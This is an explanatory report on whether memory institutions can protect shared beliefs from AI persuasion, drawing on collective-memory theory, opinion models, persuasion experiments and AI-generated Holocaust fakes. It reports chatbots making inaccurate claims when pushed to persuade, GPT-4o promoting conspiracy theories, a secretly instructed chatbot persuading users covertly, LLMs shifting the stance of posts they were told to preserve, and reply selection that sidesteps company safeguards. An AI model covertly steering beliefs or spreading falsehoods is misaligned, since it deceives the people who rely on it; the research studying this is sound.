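# Can archives, public records, journalism and oral tradition protect shared beliefs from AI persuasion?

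## What memory institutions do and what it means to anchor a belief

A memory institution is an organisation or practice that keeps evidence or accounts of events and passes them on. Examples include archives, newspapers, encyclopedias, museums and the practice of elders teaching a community's history by word of mouth. People turn to these institutions when they disagree about who signed an order, how many people died in an epidemic or where a border ran. Few people ever examine the documents themselves. Most believe an event took place because someone they trust has checked, or because they assume someone has.

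Artificial intelligence strains this arrangement. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from large amounts of text how to reply to a prompt. It can argue a case with millions of people at once, and researchers have measured how much such conversations change beliefs. Other AI systems can fabricate convincing photographs and documents. Many readers now learn about the past from a chatbot's summary and never open the article or file behind it. Whether memory institutions can still keep shared beliefs close to the evidence depends partly on how societies remember.

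### Collective memory

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs (1877–1945) gave the subject its central term, collective memory. In a 1925 book, he argued that people remember with the help of "social frameworks". These are the companions who were present and can prompt recall, and the dates, categories and habits of thought that a person learns from a group. In *The Invention of Cultural Memory*, Erll (2011) gives the example of Robinson Crusoe, who still had collective memory on his island because he went on thinking in the terms of the English middle class. Collective memory in this sense is a group's stock of shared knowledge and experience. Halbwachs held that this stock exists only in individual acts of remembering, not in a group mind, and that each person combines the frameworks of several groups, such as a family, a church and a trade.

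He also thought that memory is an unreliable record of the past. He wrote that a remembrance is largely "a reconstruction of the past achieved with data borrowed from the present", and that it builds on earlier reconstructions that had already altered the picture. Groups keep what suits their self-image and emphasize whatever suggests that they have always been the same. Halbwachs contrasted this with history, which he considered neutral and attentive to breaks in continuity. Erll points out that since the 1970s historians have treated their own writing as constructed and partial too, so he drew the contrast too sharply. A weaker contrast still holds, because historians have to show their sources and other historians can check them.

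Jan and Aleida Assmann, two German scholars of culture, later divided Halbwachs's idea in two. Communicative memory is passed on in everyday talk, without specialists or ceremonies. *Communicative and Cultural Memory* (Assmann, 2008) says it normally reaches back no further than eighty years, the span of three generations who can talk to one another. Cultural memory is kept in texts, images, rites, monuments, archives and museums, and it depends on trained people to preserve and interpret them. The two are separated by what the anthropologist Jan Vansina, who worked with oral societies in Africa, called the "floating gap". His informants knew a great deal about recent decades and the origin of the world, but very little about the time between. The gap moves forward as generations die. Assmann finds something similar in literate societies, where people rely on dates from schoolbooks and monuments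 for events beyond living memory.

The two kinds of memory overlap. Erll notes that the Second World War and the Holocaust belong to both at once, and that Wikipedia blurs the line between specialist and layman. Cultural memory is also not neutral. In Assmann's account, a group reaches back only as far as it can claim the past as "ours". But material can also sit unused in an archive and return to use later, which matters a good deal for correcting errors. Once the last witnesses are dead, nobody can answer a false claim from personal experience, and that work passes to whoever keeps the records.

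### Who keeps the account and who checks it

Archives hold records that other people made in the course of their work. Archivists document a letter's provenance, meaning its origin and history, and its chain of custody, the unbroken list of who held it and when. They do not vouch that the letter is truthful. Researchers check that by comparing it with other documents in the same file and with copies elsewhere.

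Officials have a legal duty to create public records such as land titles, court judgments and death certificates. The people with something at stake do much of the checking, as when a landowner notices a misplaced boundary. But many of these records are useful only for a short time. Wiener Festwochen's *das archiv als labor des neuen* distinguishes functional archives, which hold what people need for present action, from storage archives, and gives the example of a doctor's surgery that throws out the files of dead patients. A public record survives after it stops being useful only if someone moves it into a storage archive.

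Journalists write their accounts within hours, from witnesses and documents. Editors check them before publication, and rivals, lawyers and the people in the story check them afterwards. A printed newspaper is also hard to alter once it is published, because thousands of dated copies go out every morning and nobody can recall them all.

Oral tradition can be far stricter than casual talk. Assmann reports that in traditional Rwanda, specialists of the highest rank memorised the scripts of eighteen royal rituals and could be put to death for an error. Brahmins in India transmitted the Rigveda, a large body of sacred verse, by memory alone. Other people who know the words can catch mistakes during a performance. But Erll, Nünning and Assmann (2010) observe in *Canon and Archive* that oral cultures carry their memory in performances and do not accumulate material relics, so an account that people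 stop performing leaves little behind to consult.

None of these keepers promises that an account will never change. Historians revise accounts as part of their ordinary work, as when one finds a regimental roll, lowers a casualty estimate and publishes the reference. This is sometimes called "revisionism", but from here on this report uses the word only for rewriting well-documented events for a political purpose. How the reviser treats the evidence is a better test than the size of the change, since honest research sometimes overturns a great deal. The historian with the roll has to explain why earlier estimates were higher, and leaves the old sources where others can examine them. A political revisionist needs readers to ignore the inconvenient sources, or needs the sources gone. Applying the test takes work, because a political revisionist can also produce a "newly discovered" document,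 and somebody then has to establish where it came from.

### Three conditions for an anchor

An anchor is a source that keeps a shared belief close to the evidence while other sources push it away. To act as one, a memory institution must meet three conditions. Its record must be unaltered (integrity), and people, or the tools they rely on, must encounter it (reach) and give it weight (trust).

Suppose that in 1987 a county laboratory found lead in a small town's wells and recorded the readings in a ledger. Forty years later, a company that wants the land uses chatbots and posts to claim that the water was always clean. Any one of three failures could leave residents believing this claim. If someone has replaced the ledger's pages with false ones that show no lead, integrity has failed, and residents who consult and trust the ledger will be misinformed. If the ledger is intact but sits uncatalogued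 in a basement, and the assistant that residents ask has never had access to it, reach has failed. If residents read a faithful scan but have come to believe that the laboratory invented the readings to win a lawsuit, trust has failed.

Clifford Lynch, director of the Coalition for Networked Information, had reason to distinguish the integrity of records from public trust in them in *Managing the Cultural Record in the Information Warfare Era* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2018). An attacker who secretly alters a record wants the public to keep believing it, while one who spreads doubt about the record wants the public to stop and may not need to alter anything. A defence against tampering may therefore do nothing to protect trust.

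Lynch also described how extending a record's reach can weaken its integrity. Hundreds of libraries once held copies of the same journal. When publishers and news organisations moved their material to central servers, readers could get it more easily, but an attacker who compromised one server could now alter the text for everyone.

Integrity, as defined here, covers only what happens after someone makes the record. If a keeper enters a falsehood at the start, the document can survive unaltered, and everyone can have access to it and trust it, but the belief it anchors will be false.

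### A model of belief with fixed sources

A mathematical model of how opinions change shows why an intact record may not be enough to protect a belief. In the model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed in the 1990s, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of a fixed position, which the person never entirely gives up, and the current opinions of the people they listen to. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, describe such a person as "anchored" to the fixed position, which media may supply. They add that experiments in small and medium-size groups have validated this model, unlike many of its competitors.

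Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, placed the fixed positions in the network itself, as "stubborn agents" who influence others and never change their own minds. A newspaper or a political party could be one. The simplest case has two of them. Let 1 stand for full confidence that a documented event happened and 0 for full confidence that it did not. An institution holds position a and a persuader holds position p. Everyone gives weight u to the institution, weight v to the persuader and the remaining weight, 1 − u − v, to other people. If the average belief is now b, then after one more round it is

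u·a + v·p + (1 − u − v)·b

The average stops moving when this expression equals b. Subtracting (1 − u − v)·b from both sides leaves (u + v)·b = u·a + v·p, and so belief settles at

b = (u·a + v·p) / (u + v)

Suppose an institution has an accurate record (a = 1), a persuader denies the event (p = 0), and people give the institution a weight u of 0.10. If the persuader's weight v is 0.05, average belief settles at 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. If v rises to 0.20, it settles at 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, although the record and the institution's weight have not changed. Average belief falls to this level even if everyone starts out convinced. From a starting belief of 1, it drops to 0.80 after one round, 0.66 after two and 0.56 after three.

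Starting beliefs don't appear in the final formula, so a long-standing consensus slows the slide but cannot stop it. The final belief depends only on the ratio of u to v. Weights of 0.01 and 0.02 also lead to 0.33, though more slowly, even though people then give 97 percent of their attention to one another. This is because an opinion can be traced back from the person who holds it to the person she heard it from, and so on, until the trail reaches a fixed source, which nobody influences. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that a fixed source's share in someone's long-run average belief is the probability that a random trail of this kind ends at that source.

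The three conditions fit the formula fairly well. Integrity determines a, while reach and trust together determine u. A persuader whose weight stays at v = 0.05 can therefore lower belief to 0.33 by cutting the institution's weight, u, from 0.10 to 0.025. An institution facing v = 0.20 would have to quadruple its weight to 0.40 to bring belief back to 0.67.

An AI system can influence people's beliefs without addressing them directly. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) extends the Friedkin-Johnsen model to LLMs that edit or explain people's posts, and finds that such a system acts as an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion. Small shifts in each message can add up to a large change in belief. Suppose people start at 1, give their original conviction a weight of 0.10 and give the remaining 0.90 to what they read, and that the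 system shifts each message a tenth of the way towards 0. The system's weight, v, is then 0.90 × 0.10, or 0.09, and belief settles at 0.10/0.19, about 0.53. In the paper's tests, nine LLMs tended to shift the stance of human-written posts, for example towards gun control and against atheism, despite instructions to preserve the meaning. Those posts concerned matters of opinion, however, and a model might behave differently with a dated event.

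The model leaves out a good deal, most obviously people who reject a source outright. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause studied a population in which each person averages only with those whose opinions lie within a set distance. As *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014) recounts, if everyone also gives the truth some weight, however small, they all converge on it. This matches the formula above with v = 0. But when only some people give the truth any weight, the rest may never reach it, as *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking* (2017) explains. An archive can influence a person for whom u is zero only through acquaintances whose views are already close to his.

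An average can also hide a split. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a network of twelve people in two tight groups, joined by a single link, with one stubborn agent in each group. Most people end up giving 90 percent of the weight to their own group's stubborn agent and 10 percent to the other. The population average is one half, a position nobody holds. In this model, people meet at random and individual beliefs never settle, so the settled value is a long-run average around which each person's belief keeps moving.

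The weights in the worked example are invented, and real weights would vary between people and over time. The formula also leaves out how good an argument is, which is a serious omission if people give more weight to a source that shows its evidence.

### Correction across generations

For a few decades after an event, people who were there can contradict a false account. After that, as Halbwachs described, people reconstruct the past from earlier reconstructions, and one generation's errors pass to the next. A society corrects these errors by comparing present claims with records made earlier or by someone else, such as a census from before the dispute began, a newspaper from the morning after, or the other side's copy of a treaty. Assmann writes in *Communicative and Cultural Memory* that the past exists both as relics and traces and as a social construction. The comparison is useful only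 while the relics stay independent of the construction, and LLMs may erode that independence. Taha Yasseri warns in Verfassungsblog's *The Memory Machine* (2025) that their outputs can enter the training data of later models and reinforce one narrow version of events, and that readers can mistake the repetition of a single source for agreement among many. If someone checks a chatbot's claim against ten web pages that all derive from the same generated text, the pages will confirm the claim without adding any independent evidence for it.

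## How far conversation with AI moves beliefs

In the formula, settled belief depends heavily on v, the weight people give to a persuader. Researchers can roughly estimate v by asking people for an opinion, having them talk with a chatbot instructed to change it, and asking again. They have found large effects when they arrange the conversation, but a much smaller one when they leave it to chance.

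### The *Science* experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, and from Oxford and other universities. They recruited 76,977 UK adults through an online survey platform and had 19 LLMs argue with them about 707 political issues.

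Each participant rated a set of statements about one issue from 0 to 100, explained the rating in writing, and then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model. The model had instructions to persuade the participant to take a particular position. Afterwards the participant rated the statements again, and the researchers compared the answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

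Conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. People who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved 6.1 points, and those who talked with it moved 2.9 points more. One month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, or roughly 3 to 4 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models, their training and their instructions to see how much each contributed. The table shows the gain from each change next to the effect of a conversation without it.

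| Change to the persuader | Points gained | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 version against August 2024) | 3.50 | 8.62 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply at each turn, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| The same selection, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.34 |
| Ten times the computing power in initial training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
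| Information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after its initial training on a large body of text. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, yet the gap between them was wider than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's views. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least twelve candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama3.1-8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore avoid the large companies' models and their safeguards.

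Personalisation contributed least, although many people worry about it. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some cases details such as age, party and education. No version added more than one point.

### More claims and less accuracy

The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight kinds of instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or show that other people already agreed. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. "Deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, was less effective than the simple instruction.

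Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in effect between conditions. The strength of this link is uncertain, since the correlation across the eight kinds of instruction was 0.76 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Instructions to use facts may also change an argument's tone or structure.

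To check accuracy, the team had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate all 466,769 claims, and two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages. Their scores agreed well with the model's (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81 percent of claims counted as accurate. But when instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive model, fell from 78 to 62 percent accurate. With the same instructions, GPT-4.5 fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

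The persuasion does not seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, models make false claims because they run out of sound ones when they must produce twenty or more claims on a narrow question.

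The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In these combinations, the models made 22 claims per conversation. About 30 percent of those claims, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation. The average conversation took nine minutes, and an archivist who wanted to answer the inaccurate claims would have to look up each one.

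### Voters, debaters and petitions

In a companion study in *Nature* that tested the method on real elections, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Czarnek explained in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These shifts are small, but roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising in the two previous presidential elections.

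The effects were about three times larger among some 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles shortly before their national elections in 2025. When the researchers barred the chatbot from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that about a third of the effect remained after a month. They also report that chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although every chatbot had instructions to stick to facts.

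They also mention a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the shifts reached double digits. Americans in late 2024 had already heard a lot about Trump and Harris and probably much less about psychedelics policy. If prior knowledge explains the difference, a chatbot would change beliefs about an obscure massacre more easily than beliefs about a famous one. None of these studies tested that directly.

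AI has since outperformed people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes contests between AI and ordinary survey workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the AI models moved opinion about 5 points further than the debaters and professional canvassers did. Conversations with AI also affect behaviour. In experiments with 14,779 UK adults, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), they made people more likely to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses.

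### Using the method to correct false beliefs

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether talking with an LLM could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An LLM condensed this into a single statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model that argued against the theory and addressed their specific evidence, and rated the statement again. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). Most earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had modest effects.

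Later trials have produced smaller figures. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, which is still large for a single conversation.

In a follow-up study, *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why the dialogue works. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, they changed one feature of it at a time. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. They also halved the length of the replies, or told the model to inform and not persuade. None of these changes made much difference. The effect shrank substantially only when the model had to argue without facts or reasoning.

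Replacing the whole dialogue with one written message did not weaken the effect either. This seems to conflict with the *Science* experiments of 2025, in which conversation was much more persuasive than a message. But the messages were different. In the conspiracy experiment, the model wrote each message to answer the reasons its reader had given. This is encouraging for memory institutions, since a museum or newspaper could, without running a chatbot, answer the reasons people commonly give for doubting an event. It would have to know those reasons first, and one page could not cover them all.

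Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who thought that fraud had occurred in the 2020 US presidential election, a belief that public records bear on directly. An AI that fact-checked each person's own claim lowered confidence in it compared with both a conversation on another subject and a simple statement that the claim was wrong. The second comparison matters because institutions often correct the public this way, announcing a conclusion without presenting the evidence they have on file. The people who believed most strongly in fraud changed their views the most.

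The approach also worked on antisemitic conspiracy theories, according to the Anti-Defamation League's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, which describes a study the League supported. It even worked soon after an event, before investigators had established much. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. More was known early on about the gunman and his motives in the Kirk case than in the Trump case, and the model relied heavily on that information.

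### Does the truth have an advantage?

If evidence persuades people, accurate accounts might win because more evidence supports them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an LLM to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false.

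The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it, and the difference in size between the two effects was too small to be reliable. OpenAI's standard GPT-4o produced much the same result and promoted the theories just as readily. Participants thought the model gave better arguments and more new information when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one. However, 16 percent of people who heard the case against a theory moved 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

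Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in false belief to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, refused almost every request to promote a theory. These safeguards protect people only if a model's operator keeps them in place.

The researchers also corrected everyone they had misled. In a second conversation, an AI told participants that the first had deceived them and rebutted each of its false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its starting level. One participant began 49 percent sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, reached 99 percent after the first conversation, and ended at 10 percent after the correction.

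Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a record against an AI persuader, but its conditions favoured the record. Every participant in that group received the correction immediately, from a corrector that knew exactly which falsehoods they had heard. The correction was also another AI conversation, so the result cannot show how people would weigh a national archive or a newspaper against a chatbot that contradicted it. In real life, a correction may come months later from an institution that the persuader has already attacked, and many of the people who need it will never see it. An experiment on those conditions would have to vary who gives the correction and how late it arrives, and let the persuader reply.

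### Persuasion outside an experiment

All of these studies ensured that a conversation took place. Participants in the *Science* experiments could collect their fee after two rounds but stayed for seven on average, so they did not continue only for the money. But they had signed up for a survey, and the researchers had chosen the subject. Participants in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

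Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who first used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The researchers chose this policy because few Americans hold firm views on it and because it is easy to bring up when people talk about jobs or money.

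Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have shifted about 1 percent of votes and the open conversation 21 percent.

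The chatbot had few chances to persuade, which explains part of the gap. It brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to the site to encourage talk about the economy. But people who heard the chatbot's case moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the others.

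Users rated the persuasive version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. But the researchers gave the models only mild instructions and did not train them to persuade, so a determined company might change users' beliefs more.

Tadepalli argues that there is no real-world evidence of AI persuasion, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns already experimenting with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, in some cases to persuade voters. Without a control group, it is hard to establish whether such messages changed votes.

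It is also unclear how far results about policy apply to history. Most of the 707 issues in the *Science* experiments, such as basic income, were questions that no document could settle. The conspiracy experiments are a better guide to disputes over documented events, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues deliberately chose theories that people were unsure about. Someone who is certain that a famine happened, because her grandparents lived through it, may be much harder to persuade.

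Beliefs about history may be more exposed than beliefs about policy in one respect. The hidden chatbot struggled because its users seldom raised the right subject, but a student who asks a chatbot what caused a famine has already raised it and expects a full answer. The reply could include several hundred words of apparent evidence, which is much closer to the open conversation than to the passing mention.

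### Simulated agreement

So far the persuader has been a single chatbot, but an operator could run many AI accounts, each with its own name, history and style, and have them agree with one another in public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that AI already writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums, and that covert influence operations reportedly use it for two-way conversations.

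The formula for settled belief shows why the number of false accounts could matter, even if none is persuasive on its own. Suppose an archive has position 1 and weight 0.10, and a reader gives each stranger in an online discussion a weight of 0.01. One false account that always argues for 0 would leave belief at 0.10/0.11, or 0.91. Twenty such accounts would have a combined weight of 0.20, the same as the stronger persuader in the earlier example, and belief would again settle at 0.33. If the reader learned that one operator ran all twenty and treated them as a single stranger, belief would return to 0.91.

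The weight of 0.01 is invented, and a real one can't be estimated from experiments with single chatbots. The closest evidence is from the *Science* experiments, where instructing a model to show that other people agreed persuaded participants less than facts did. But those participants had only one chatbot's claim that many people agreed, while a reader who sees twenty apparent strangers reach the same conclusion may think she has checked for herself that people agree.

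## Fabricated images of the Holocaust and what fakes do to memory

The chatbots that Hackenburg and Costello tested used words, so participants could at least tell that the chatbots were arguing for something. A fabricated photograph can change what people believe without any visible argument. AI-generated pictures of concentration camp prisoners began to appear on social media in the spring of 2025. By the end of that year users were seeing them "very frequently", and some sites received a new one every minute, says Iris Groschek, a historian at Hamburg's Holocaust memorials, in CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day* (2026). Nobody had tampered with the memorials' own photographs and documents, but the fakes could keep that record from reaching people and weaken their trust in it.

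### Who makes the pictures

In August 2025 the BBC traced many of the images to a network of content creators in Pakistan. The pictures showed scenes such as a prisoner playing the violin or lovers meeting at a camp fence, and they attracted tens of thousands of likes and shares. The creators earned money through a programme in which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays selected users for popular posts. Fazal Rahman, who worked in the same Facebook groups but said he made no Holocaust images himself, did not know what the word "Holocaust" meant when reporters first asked him. He estimated that a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month if it attracted Western viewers, whose views were worth about eight times as much as those from Asia. In one instructional video, a creator asked a chatbot for historical events to use as material, and the Holocaust was among its answers.

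Some posts use the names of real people. In *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, Summers describes a supposed childhood photograph of Peter Kraus, a retired doctor in Queensland. It showed him at eight without the glasses he wore at that age. The text beneath it gave his birthplace as Czechoslovakia and described his deportation to Auschwitz. He was not born there, and bombing had diverted his train before it reached the camp. Kraus had published a memoir in 2020 and was still alive to contradict the post. Olga Horak, another survivor whose face the spammers invented, died in 2024, so her grandson had to respond on her behalf.

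Most of these posts reach few people. *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, Possin's study for the Neuengamme memorial in Hamburg, examined 100 fakes posted on Facebook between June and August 2026, half of them still images and half videos. The median post received 115 likes and four comments, and the most popular received 2,307 likes. Possin began by searching for Neuengamme and avoided taking too many posts from any one account, so the sample may not be typical. But it included 60 accounts, nearly all writing for an English-speaking audience. Possin considers the volume of posts a bigger problem than the popularity of any single one.

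Possin also found that a third of the fakes showed prisoners helping one another and 28 percent showed grateful survivors with their Allied liberators. Only 11 percent included anyone dead or badly injured. Sixty-one of the 100 fakes were in black and white, and 27 of the 42 posts with hashtags used #neverforget. He concludes that the fakes romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down.

### The open letter and the response

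On 13 January 2026, German memorials, archives and museums published an open letter to the platforms, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (Gedenkstätten Hamburg, 2026). The first signatories included the memorials at Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald and Dachau, the Arolsen Archives and the Jewish Museum Berlin. They saw two motives behind the images. "Content farms" use the emotional force of the Holocaust to earn advertising revenue with little effort, while other producers want to dilute the facts, reverse the roles of victim and perpetrator, or spread revisionist accounts. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald memorial, gave pictures of well-fed prisoners as an example of the second motive. The signatories offered no figures for either motive, though Possin's sample looks much more like the work of content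 farms.

The memorials asked platforms to look for such material without waiting for complaints, and to let users report it as misinformation. They wanted accounts that spread it to lose access to every scheme that pays for content. They also asked platforms to label all AI-generated material, remove anything that breaks the labelling rule, and work with memorials and archives on better detection. The signatories wrote that AI could be useful in teaching history, and did not object to the technology itself.

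Two weeks later, Groschek said that TikTok had replied. The company wanted to exclude the accounts from payment and introduce automated checks. Meta and the other American companies had not answered.

Meta's rules help explain why many of the pictures stayed online. *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* (Čejková) recounts how the company switched in July 2024 from removing manipulated media as misinformation to labelling it. A year later, Meta had not acted on complaints about the Holocaust images, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail (2025). When the BBC sent Meta a list of pages, the company took them down for spam and inauthentic behaviour, but said the images themselves broke no content policy. Meta does prohibit Holocaust denial and distortion, but its director of content policy said in April 2026 that it removes such posts "not because it's false, which it is,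 but because it's antisemitic" (Jewish Insider, *Meta defends content moderation policies*, 2026). On that reasoning, the rules could prohibit a picture of well-fed prisoners but would allow one of an invented girl with a violin and a sympathetic caption.

Removal figures for antisemitic posts are therefore a poor guide to how platforms handle the sentimental fakes. CyberWell's *AI Generated Antisemitism* (2026) puts the removal rate for AI-generated antisemitic posts in its dataset at 88.2 percent on TikTok and 67 percent on Meta's platforms. Labels matter more for the sentimental fakes, and Meta applies them unevenly. In Possin's sample, it had labelled 26 of the 50 still images but only 8 of the 50 videos. Users had pointed out the use of AI under about one post in five. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that the company relies too much on users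 to disclose AI video and on staff to escalate doubtful cases. In *Studie*, Wannenmacher (2026) describes large gaps in labelling on TikTok, X and YouTube as well as Instagram, and warns readers not to take a missing label as proof that something is real.

Governments have mostly backed labelling too. *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery*, by Rinke and Mackenzie, reports that the German culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, supported the memorials within days and said platforms should remove the images where necessary. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required those who use AI systems to label deepfakes, meaning deceptively realistic images, audio or video. Obviously unreal material is exempt, and satire and film have lighter duties, according to the German government press release *Neue Transparenzpflichten für KI in Deutschland* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Companies whose systems generate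 images must also mark them in a form that software can read. They have until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems that were on the market before August, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). These rules may reach the large AI companies, but European regulators will struggle to enforce them against an anonymous page run from Pakistan.

In October 2026 the German government and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also gave €400,000 to a project that helps archives prove their digitised files are genuine but does nothing to stop the fakes. Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen* says that the Dachau and Flossenbürg memorials have run the first pilots.

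### How fake photographs change memory

Psychologists studied doctored photographs long before AI could produce them. In *Changing history*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed 299 people in Italy, aged 19 to 84, genuine or altered pictures of two protests. One was the photograph of a lone man facing a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in Beijing in 1989, and the altered version had crowds of onlookers on either side. The other showed a peaceful march in Rome against the Iraq war in 2003, and the altered version had riot police and a masked demonstrator added.

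People who saw the altered Beijing picture estimated that more people had taken part. Those who saw the altered Rome picture remembered more violence, injuries and property damage, and said they would be less willing to join future protests. Few Italians had been in Beijing, so most participants relied on what they had learned from the news. People who learn about the camps from photographs and school lessons are in a similar position. If two added figures can make a march seem more violent, a steady supply of rescue scenes might make the camps seem gentler, although the experiment did not test this.

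In *False memories of fabricated political events*, Frenda, Knowles and colleagues (2013) asked each of more than 5,000 readers of the online magazine *Slate* about three real political events and one of five invented ones, which came with a doctored photograph. About half said they remembered the false event, and 27 percent said they had seen it on the news. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to remember Barack Obama shaking hands with the president of Iran, while liberals more often remembered George W. Bush on holiday with a baseball star during Hurricane Katrina. People seem to accept a false picture more readily when it fits what they already think of the person in it. The photographs may not fully explain the false memories, however, because every false event had one and some readers might have accepted the description alone.

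Robert Nash's *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs* (2018) is the most directly relevant to labelling. Nash showed participants photographs of two British events, the 2012 Olympic torch relay and the 2011 wedding of Prince William and Kate Middleton. Some participants saw a genuine photograph, others saw a convincing fake with protesters and unrest added, and a third group saw an obvious fake. The obvious fake carried a written notice that it was not authentic in the torch experiment, and was deliberately badly edited in the two wedding experiments. The convincing fakes had small effects on some of the participants' beliefs about the event, and the obvious fakes had similar effects.

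Nash's explanation is that a picture makes a scene more familiar and easier to imagine, so the scene later comes to mind easily and people mistake that ease for a sign that it happened. A label corrects what viewers think of the picture but may leave the impression in place. The effects Nash found were small, and a label still helps someone who is deciding whether to share a post. But his results suggest that cutting off payment for fakes, so that fewer are made, would protect memory better than labelling them all.

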